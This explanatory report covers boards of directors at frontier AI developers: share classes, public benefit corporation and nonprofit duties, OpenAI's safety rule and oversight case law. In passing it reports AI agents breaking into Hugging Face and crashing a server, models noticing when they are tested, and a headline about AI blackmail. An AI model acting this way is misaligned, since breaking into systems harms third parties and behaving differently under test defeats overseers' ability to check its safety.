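# Boards of directors at frontier AI companies: their duties, their membership and their authority over development

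## What a board of directors does and why AI companies strain the model

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company. The directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and are legally accountable for how they use that power. Company law developed around banks, railways and manufacturers, and now also governs frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which makes Grok and belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Some of these companies tell the public, and lately their investors, that their technology could remake the economy or, if people handle it badly, endanger everyone alive. If they are right,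 a few dozen directors have a say in decisions that affect far more people than the companies' owners.

### How authority runs through a company

Authority in an American corporation starts with the stockholders, who invest money in exchange for shares. Their main power is to elect the directors, though they also vote on a few fundamental changes such as a merger. They do not run the company and cannot give orders to anyone inside it. The directors act by majority vote, and no director can commit the company alone. The board appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other officers run the business, which includes hiring staff, signing contracts and, at an AI developer, planning which models to train. A person can be both an officer and a director. For example, Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and his sister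 Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board.

Most directors have other jobs and meet several times a year, so boards hand the detailed work to committees. Typically one committee checks the accounts, another sets executives' pay and another proposes new directors. Anthropic has added one for safety and risk. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, that committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee like this depends heavily on what officers choose to tell it.

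Directors owe fiduciary duties, which means the law requires them to serve the interests entrusted to them loyally and carefully, as a guardian must when managing a child's inheritance. What these duties require depends on the company's legal form.

Officers who sit on a board have to judge their own work, so stock exchanges normally require a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent. An independent director has no management job at the company and no material tie to it, and each exchange defines the test. The exchanges relax some of their independence rules for a controlled company, one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and KSL reports that it uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Its lead independent director, who in most companies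 speaks for the other independent directors, is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

The simplest rule for electing directors is one share, one vote. Companies can depart from it by issuing several share classes, each with its own rights to votes and profits, and Anthropic has gone a long way in this direction. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus for buyers of its shares, describes five classes:

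- Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each and a claim on profits.
- Class N shares, which mostly go to strategic business partners, carry the same claim on profits and generally no vote.
- A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders, through a company they own together, 50.1% of the votes on general matters.
- Class T stock lets the Trust (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake) elect a majority of the directors.
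- Class E shares give employees other than the co-founders a vote on certain limited matters.

The last three carry no claim on profits and exist only to allocate votes. All the Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An investor who bought every Class A share still could not fill one board seat against the founders' wishes. The founders' own Class A holdings, which the same article lists, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly an eighth of the company at the price of its public offering. Their voting power is therefore about four times their share of ownership.

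### Three legal forms

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations. Their directors are supposed to pursue the long-run interests of the company and its stockholders. They may spend money on safety or turn down a profitable product if they can connect the decision to those interests.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) may pay dividends to its stockholders. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

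A nonprofit has no stockholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its directors serve a charitable purpose, and a state attorney general supervises them on the public's behalf. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that its founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. The company has since become a hybrid, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), appoints and removes the directors of a for-profit PBC that runs the business and has outside investors. In *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, Latsonas (2026) asks whether OpenAI can save both humanity and its shareholders, a question the hybrid form leaves to the company's directors.

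Four of the five developers now answer to boards of listed companies. Alphabet and Meta sold shares to the public years ago. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest base offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it would not go ahead (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

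| Developer | Company whose board decides | Legal form | Who controls the election of directors | Listing, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | PBC under a nonprofit | The Foundation | Unlisted |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | PBC | The Trust (four of seven seats); the co-founders (the other three) | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | Listed |
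| Meta | Meta Platforms | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Listed |
| xAI | SpaceX | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Listed, since June 2026 |

Outside investors control none of these boards. The legal procedure at the listed companies roughly follows the textbook account, in which stockholders at large choose the directors, but the outcome depends on founders and, at Anthropic, on trustees as well.

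### What the companies claim about the stakes, and which claims bind them

OpenAI made the broadest claim about whom it serves, writing in its 2018 Charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Its mission there concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

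The Charter's sentence about humanity uses the term "fiduciary duty" without creating the legal relation, because such a duty needs someone who can enforce it and humanity cannot go to court. The Charter is a statement of policy. OpenAI published new principles in 2026, and according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, a blog post comparing the texts, they omit both the fiduciary sentence and the promise to stop competing with a rival project and assist it. The Charter may still have some indirect force. In its *November Update*, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, appears to count the Charter, including that promise, among the commitments that survived. On that reading, the state attorneys general, who set conditions on the restructuring, have some leverage over the promise, but members of the public have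 none.

The Foundation's charitable purpose has a firmer legal basis because it is in the articles of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the articles as stating that the organisation exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not for "the private gain of any person". The directors owe a duty to that purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if the directors betray it. The purpose is very broad, though, and a mission statement can change while the purpose stays the same. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Anthropic's certificate similarly requires its directors to consider the long-term benefit of humanity, but the law gives them wide discretion over how much weight it should have.

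The risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passage that drew headlines is more guarded than the headlines were, because it reports a concern that others hold and attaches a condition to it. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints the passage in full: people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

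Some of the plainer admissions in Anthropic's IPO filing may matter more to a board than its warning of existential risks. The company told investors that its models might notice when it is testing them, and that this places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). It also acknowledged that safety work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, and that revenue depends on a steady run of new models. Directors normally learn about a product from the officers who make it, but here the officers concede that they cannot fully check it themselves.

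These statements carry legal weight, but only towards investors. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company, and the directors who signed the filing, over a material falsehood or omission. The State of AI notes that a company which had long discussed existential risk with little legal risk was now doing so under liability. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of what management takes seriously than an essay or an interview, but it is poor evidence of how likely the harm is, because lawyers have little reason to leave a risk factor out. The warning also does not oblige Anthropic to make its models safer, and describing a risk accurately weakens the case of an investor who later loses money because of it.

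### The people outside the vote

Company law gives the vote to stockholders alone, and the explanation is reasonable. They are paid last, out of whatever remains, so they have the strongest reason to want the company well run. Employees and lenders are protected by the contracts they negotiate, customers can take their business elsewhere, and a stranger whom the company injures can sue for damages. The prospect of paying those damages gives the board a reason to prevent the injury, even if the directors care only about profit.

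Most people harmed by an AI catastrophe would own no shares in the developer and might never have used its products, so they would have had no shareholder vote and no business to withdraw. Damages would not help them much either. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. That is about $16 for each of the world's eight billion people, and the company had already committed some $895 billion to future purchases and leases. Stockholders would owe nothing beyond what they had paid for their shares. No payment could compensate victims who had died. Even for smaller harms, legal recourse is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company itself considers the law unsettled on injuries caused by automated systems.

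A board that serves stockholders faithfully has some reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them along with everyone else, but sharing that danger is a weak check on people who keep the profits from risking it. In an invented example, releasing a model would add $100 billion to the value of a company worth $1.1 trillion, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the scale that American regulators use, the expected loss is $8 trillion for humanity, 80 times the gain, but only $1,000 for each person. Anyone who owned more than about $11,000 of the stock would therefore expect a net gain from voting for the release. This calculation assumes that stockholders care only about themselves, and it leaves out any good the model would do for people who own no stock.

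Members of the public can now buy shares. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of its offering for retail investors. These investors can buy a vote for $83, but they have little influence over the board because they are a permanent minority, and most of the world's population will never hold a vote at all.

Anthropic identified part of this difficulty years before it went public. It observed in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form allows directors to balance the public interest against stockholders' returns, but does not make them directly accountable to the other people their decisions affect.

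## What directors owe under three legal forms

Most of the law on directors' duties comes from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and the majority of large listed American companies are incorporated. Delaware's judges developed the rules for ordinary corporations case by case, and the rules for public benefit corporations and nonprofits are variations on them. SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024. The Texas statute differs in detail, but directors there owe similar basic duties.

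### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to gather the important information that is reasonably available before a decision and to consider it. A director who approves a merger without asking what the company is worth breaches this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own or a friend's. A director would breach it by steering an overpriced contract for computer chips to a supplier he secretly owns. Judges treat the duty to monitor serious risks as part of loyalty.

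A bad outcome does not prove a breach of either duty. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A stockholder who sues has to allege facts that contradict the presumption, such as a director's personal interest in the transaction or gross negligence in preparing for it. Without such facts, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. If the stockholder overcomes the presumption, the directors normally have to prove that the transaction was fair. Judges defer to directors partly because judges know less about business and see every decision with hindsight. Another reason is that directors who had to pay for every decision that lost money would avoid risks that their stockholders want them to take.

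Gross negligence is hard to prove, but Delaware's Supreme Court found it in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a short talk by the chief executive and without a valuation study. The ruling exposed them to very large damages and alarmed other boards. Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets a company add a clause to its certificate of incorporation freeing directors from damages for carelessness. Most large companies now have such a clause, but it cannot protect a director who was disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. A judge can also still block a careless decision before it takes effect.

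At an AI developer with such a clause, a director who approves a dangerous model after a superficial briefing will probably not owe stockholders money for it if he had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith.

### How far an ordinary board can go for the public

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising website craigslist, is the case usually cited on the limits of corporate generosity. Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, controlled the company, let people post most listings for free and had little interest in raising profits. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares. After eBay launched a rival site, the two men used their control of the board to adopt a "poison pill", a plan that would heavily dilute eBay's stake if eBay bought more stock. They argued that the plan would protect craigslist's culture of community service from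 eBay after their deaths.

Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down but left alone the free listings, which nobody had challenged. He objected that the directors had used corporate power against a stockholder to defend a purpose that, by their own account, was not about the value of the company. They had chosen a for-profit form and accepted eBay as an investor, so they had to promote the corporation's value for its stockholders' benefit. He applied the business judgment rule to another measure against eBay, which staggered the directors' terms, and upheld it.

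Boards rarely run into this limit, because a commercial reason for public-spirited conduct is nearly always available. The directors do not have to prove that the benefit they expect for stockholders will arrive. An Illinois court applied this principle generously in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). The president of the Chicago Cubs had refused to install lights for night baseball games, reportedly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. A stockholder sued, complaining that the team was losing money. The court dismissed the case, observing that a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark. The directors of Alphabet or Meta can cite stronger reasons for delaying a model, including lawsuits, regulation, the trust of business customers and the risk that good researchers will resign.

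Even when the law lets a board spend money on safety, its directors have financial reasons to spend less. Anthropic pointed out, when it explained its Trust, that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors of an ordinary corporation, and that companies often pay directors in stock.

The long-term argument is weakest when a board sells the company for cash. Stockholders then no longer own any of the business, so its future gains cannot make up for a lower price. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors selling control must seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders, and judges examine their work more closely than usual. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis applied this rule to Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation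 by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police the public square.

Gadinis slightly overstates the rule. Delaware boards can refuse a high bid, and in 2011 Chancellor Chandler let the directors of the gas supplier Airgas keep turning down $70 a share. Those directors believed the company was worth at least $78 a share. Twitter's directors could not have relied in the same way on distrust of Musk's judgment about public debate, unless they could connect it to the value of the shares. PBC law lets directors act on such a reason even without that connection.

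### The PBC statute, step by step

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) form in 2013. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the public benefit that a PBC names in its certificate of incorporation can be a positive effect on people other than stockholders, or a reduction of negative effects, so making AI less dangerous would qualify.

The directors' central duty, under Section 365(a), is to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and the stated benefit. At Anthropic, the people materially affected might include users of Claude, workers whose jobs it changes and possible victims of its misuse. The statute does not weight or rank the three, and directors may balance them differently from one decision to the next.

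Section 365(b) makes that balance very hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". On the last point, a plaintiff must show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, not just that most would have decided differently. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) likens this part of the test to the law of waste, where a plaintiff must show that the company received nothing for what it gave.

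Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they stand to gain from the stated benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A person injured by a model can sue the company for damages, as she could sue any other company, but she can't sue its directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance competing interests.

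Under section 365(c), unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of the damages shield. At a company with a section 102(b)(7) clause, the director therefore owes no damages for that failure. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with large holdings can vote on how much of the stockholders' money to spend on the public.

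The Delaware Court of Chancery first applied these provisions to a change of control on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) called the decision landmark guidance. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. In January 2025 the company was about to fall below the minimum cash balance that its loan agreements required. Two funds that already held its debt and stock offered new financing in return for an option to convert about $109 million of debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 financing round, and full conversion would have raised the funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

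Holders of more than half the stock objected to the deal and demanded a vote. The chief executive and the company's lawyer also recommended a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Stockholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed every claim. He held that the Revlon duty to concentrate on stockholder value cannot apply to directors whom the statute requires to balance stockholders' interests with others. He also held that the plaintiffs had not alleged facts that would take the committee outside the safe harbour of section 365(b). They had conceded that the committee members were disinterested and not grossly negligent. They complained that the committee had not looked thoroughly enough for better financing, an objection that concerns only the stockholders' interest.

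The case suggests that the statute protects directors, since those who handed control to lenders won dismissal without having to prove that the deal helped any students. Its value as a precedent is limited, though. As Gibson Dunn noted, the judge was ruling on a weak complaint before any evidence was in, and a higher court may disagree. He also left open whether judges should examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions and ask whether the board balanced the competing interests reasonably. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, advised PBC boards to keep a clear record that they had considered the relevant interests.

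If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have refused Musk's offer for the sake of public debate and given that as their reason. They could also have accepted it after considering the public and deciding that the price mattered more.

### Loyalty to a charitable purpose

A nonprofit's directors also owe care and loyalty, but a nonprofit has no stockholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to complete its restructuring, the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". The beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Delaware's attorney general represents them.

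This duty still allows directors to think commercially. The Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, a holding that Not For Private Gain (2026) valued at close to $200 billion. Its directors may consider what the holding is worth because the money can pay for charitable work, but they may not treat profit as a goal in itself or run the organisation to enrich its investors. Courts generally give charity directors as much latitude over methods as business directors, so the limits on what they may do depend heavily on how the charity's purpose is worded.

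Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed in OpenAI's tax filings that the company had removed safety language from its mission statement, and described the change in The Conversation. In the forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, it dropped both safety and the promise about financial return, and gave its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim concluded that OpenAI was now putting profits ahead of safety, and that it would be hard to hold either of its boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

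Deleting "safely" from the tax form probably changed no legal duty, because the directors' duty comes from the articles of incorporation. The purpose clause that Not For Private Gain quoted from the articles did not contain the word either, so the deletion brought OpenAI's public description into line with its binding purpose. Safety is arguably implicit in that clause, since AI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including safe development. But an implied aim is easier to argue away than a stated one. Ebrahim has a point that the public lost a standard it could have held OpenAI to, and he found no indication in the California memorandum that the attorney general knew of the change.

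### OpenAI's special rule for safety decisions

A rule that the attorneys general obtained in October 2025 protects safety more firmly. It addressed a weakness of the PBC form that Not For Private Gain had raised in a letter about OpenAI's restructuring plan. At the time of the letter, directors of OpenAI's commercial arm had a primary duty to the charitable mission. At a PBC, they would only have to balance the mission against other interests, unless the new company's certificate changed that default.

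OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation changes its directors' duties only on safety and security issues. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the certificate must require the board to "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice uses nearly the same words and extends them to the enterprise "and its technology". The California text also covers members of the Safety and Security Committee, the committee of the Foundation's board that can require OpenAI to halt a release.

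The legal basis is section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which gives a board authority over the company except where the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A restriction in the certificate binds directors much more firmly than a company policy does. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* confirms that OpenAI Group included the rule in its certificate of 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treated the rule as the most important improvement on the original plan, though the coalition still thought the restructuring was contrary to the charity's mission.

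The rule's effect depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase, according to Not For Private Gain. The phrase presumably covers the release of a model with dangerous capabilities but not the price of a subscription. But a board's budget and scheduling decisions can also affect safety, such as when it divides computing power between safety research and a new product, or sets a training schedule that leaves little time for tests. If OpenAI classes such decisions as ordinary business, its directors can weigh investors' interests as they would at any PBC.

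The mission is also broad enough to allow commercial arguments. A director could not vote to release a model on the grounds that investors want the revenue, but she could argue that the release serves humanity because revenue pays for safety research, or because a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. That argument might be true, but someone still has to test whether she believes it.

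Outsiders can hardly tell whether directors follow this rule. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with it. The coalition inferred this from OpenAI's conduct before the attack, including its decision to resume cyber tests three days after agents had crashed an internal server. Those facts suggest poor safety management, but they don't show whether any director took investors' interests into account, or whether the board knew about the tests.

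Nearly all of OpenAI's directors sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which complicates their duties further. They owe the same loyalty in both roles on safety issues, but not on a financing round, where the Foundation's board must serve the mission and OpenAI Group's board must balance the mission against stockholders' returns. The same people may vote on both boards. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their duties, but this is a mild remedy, and having different directors on each board would mostly avoid the conflict.

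### One delay under each form

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and testers find that users can sometimes get past its filters and obtain help with biological weapons. Fixing the problem would delay release by six months and cost the company $10 billion in profit. The directors estimate that the delay would also save the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and prevent $50 billion in expected harm to other people. It would leave stockholders $9 billion worse off and everyone taken together $41 billion better off. Assume that releasing the model now would be lawful, since directors of any company breach their duty if they knowingly make it break the law.

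| Legal form | What the board may do | What it must do | What it may not do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporation | Delay or release, for an honest reason tied to the company's long-term value | Inform itself and act in good faith for the company and its stockholders | Delay for the public's sake while conceding that stockholders will only lose |
| PBC | Delay at the stockholders' expense, or release for the revenue | Weigh stockholders, people affected and the stated benefit | Leave any of the three out of account |
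| OpenAI Group, on a safety issue | Delay or release, whichever serves the mission | Consider only the mission | Count the $10 billion as a loss to stockholders |
| Nonprofit | Delay or release, whichever serves its purpose | Pursue the charitable purpose | Release in order to enrich investors or insiders |

With these figures, an ordinary board would repeat craigslist's mistake if its minutes recorded that it accepted a $9 billion loss to stockholders purely to protect strangers. The directors could delay safely if they believed that a reputation for caution would earn back more than $10 billion over the years, and no judge would check the forecast. They could not falsely claim to believe this, because giving a reason they know is false is bad faith. In practice nobody can value a reputation to within $9 billion, so directors who want to delay can usually do so honestly.

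The PBC board could record the true figures and delay the release because of them. It could also consider the same figures and release the model because it decides that the company needs the $10 billion to stay competitive. Section 365(b) would protect both decisions if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, because a sensible person might approve either.

Directors at OpenAI Group would not count the $10 billion as a loss to investors, so the case for waiting would be much stronger. A director who still favoured release would have to justify it by the mission, for example by pointing to urgent medical uses. The Safety and Security Committee could overrule a board decision to release. OpenAI faced a broadly similar choice in September 2026, when, according to CNA, it scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns.

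A nonprofit that ran the business itself, as OpenAI originally did, would have no stockholders to lose money. Its directors could treat the $10 billion as money for future charitable work and weigh it against the $50 billion of harm. That comparison would favour delay unless they expected each dollar to do at least five dollars' worth of good.

### Whether a PBC board must put humanity first

Section 365(a) lets Anthropic's directors decide how much weight to give each of the three interests they balance. They therefore don't have to put humanity ahead of investors, despite the company's stated purpose and even though two of the three interests belong to people other than stockholders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust with the company, correctly wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue the stockholders'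 interests together with the others.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the board may not resolve conflicts in the shareholders' favour, CNA reports. It adds that the law protects directors who make informed and disinterested decisions after considering all three interests. In the example, investors could not force Anthropic to release the model, nor could the public force the company to hold it back. A board that released it after a serious discussion would have done everything the statute requires.

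The word "must" does have some effect, because a PBC board has to consider the public, while an ordinary board can ignore the public's interests whenever they don't affect the company's value. Directors who never discussed the people their model might harm would breach section 365(a), even if they never faced a penalty. Some directors will also take the duty seriously without any threat of a lawsuit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law gives directors little guidance then, because it protects them whichever way they decide.

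A company that wants a stricter duty can write one into its certificate, as OpenAI Group did for safety and security under pressure from two attorneys general. Section 365(c) also lets a PBC provide in its certificate that a failure to balance the three interests counts as disloyalty or bad faith. Directors would then lose their protection from damages for that failure, which would give them a personal financial reason to take the public's interests seriously.

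## The duty to monitor catastrophic risk

The business judgment rule protects decisions, but many disasters begin with something that directors never discussed, because nobody told them about it and they had not asked. Directors also have an oversight duty, usually called the Caremark duty, which covers what a board should find out. It comes closer than any other part of company law to requiring a board to watch for catastrophe, but stockholders rarely win a case with it.

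### From Caremark to bad faith

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after its employees gave doctors illegal payments for referring patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings such problems to them in time. The directors paid nothing under the settlement, and Allen thought they would probably have won the case.

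Ten years later the state's highest court adopted his approach in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, a case brief. AmSouth already had policies for such reports, and an employee had not followed them. The court dismissed the claim against the directors. Under its test, directors breach the oversight duty in one of two ways:

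- They make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting and control.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring the warnings it produces.

Both grounds for liability require bad faith. A board that tries to monitor a risk and does it badly has been careless, and the damages shield in most companies' certificates covers carelessness. *Stone* treated good faith as part of the duty of loyalty, which the shield doesn't cover. The law firm Morris James inferred in *Supreme Court Interprets the Duty to Act in Good Faith* that a plaintiff may have to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. The standard of conduct is therefore low, but a director who falls below it can owe damages personally.

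Directors can breach this duty by failing to seek warnings or by ignoring them. If only ignored warnings counted, directors could protect themselves by never asking for any. In 2023, a Delaware judge ruled in a case about harassment at McDonald's that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. A head of safety who consciously keeps serious warnings from the board can therefore be liable too.

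### What two boards lacked

In 2015 listeria, a foodborne bacterium, spread through the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States, and three customers died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped all production and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Jack Marchand, a stockholder, sued the directors. A lower court dismissed his claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

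Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must pass on bad test results. Managers knew that tests had found listeria in some plants, but *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) points out that the minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of those results. Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals and that inspectors visited its plants. The court answered that these arrangements kept managers informed but did not show that the directors had made any effort themselves. Chief Justice Leo Strine left boards wide discretion over how to design a monitoring system, as long as they "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put one in place.

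The ruling only allowed the suit to continue. Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*. A board committee took over the stockholder's claims, investigated them, and in 2024 returned them to the estate of Marchand, who had since died. A $60 million settlement of a related lawsuit in 2020 did not end the case. The trial ran from February to late March 2026 and was the first of an oversight claim to be completed in a Delaware court. A similar trial of Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders, over warnings about the misuse of Facebook data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had ended on its second day when the parties settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*.

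Witnesses at the Blue Bell trial disagreed about how much the company's leaders knew. Former CEO Kruse testified that leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). The vice president of operations testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that Kruse stopped further tests and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). Even after this testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable because bad faith is so hard to prove.

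The Boeing case concerned a much larger company, two of whose 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let stockholders proceed with claims that the directors had breached the oversight duty in both ways. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and employees' safety complaints had no way to reach the directors. The stockholders alleged that managers told the board about safety only when they chose to, and that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem and let the aircraft keep flying.

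Boeing's directors settled within months for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. The case shows that oversight claims can change a board and produce a large payment without a trial, but the directors themselves paid nothing and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

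### Why lawful risks mostly fall outside the duty

Food and aircraft manufacturers work under detailed safety law, so a board that ignores safety at such a company also ignores possible breaches of the law. Delaware judges have been much less willing to find a breach of the oversight duty when a company took a lawful risk and lost. In 2009 Chancellor William Chandler dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the American mortgage market. He reasoned that courts leave it to directors to decide how much lending risk a bank should take.

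A closer comparison for an AI developer is the 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers working for Russia had hidden malicious code in its product and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. Stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in more than two years before the attack became public. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit even though cybersecurity was plainly vital to the business. The stockholders had not shown that SolarWinds, as opposed to the hackers, had broken the law, and a board committee was at least nominally responsible for the risk.

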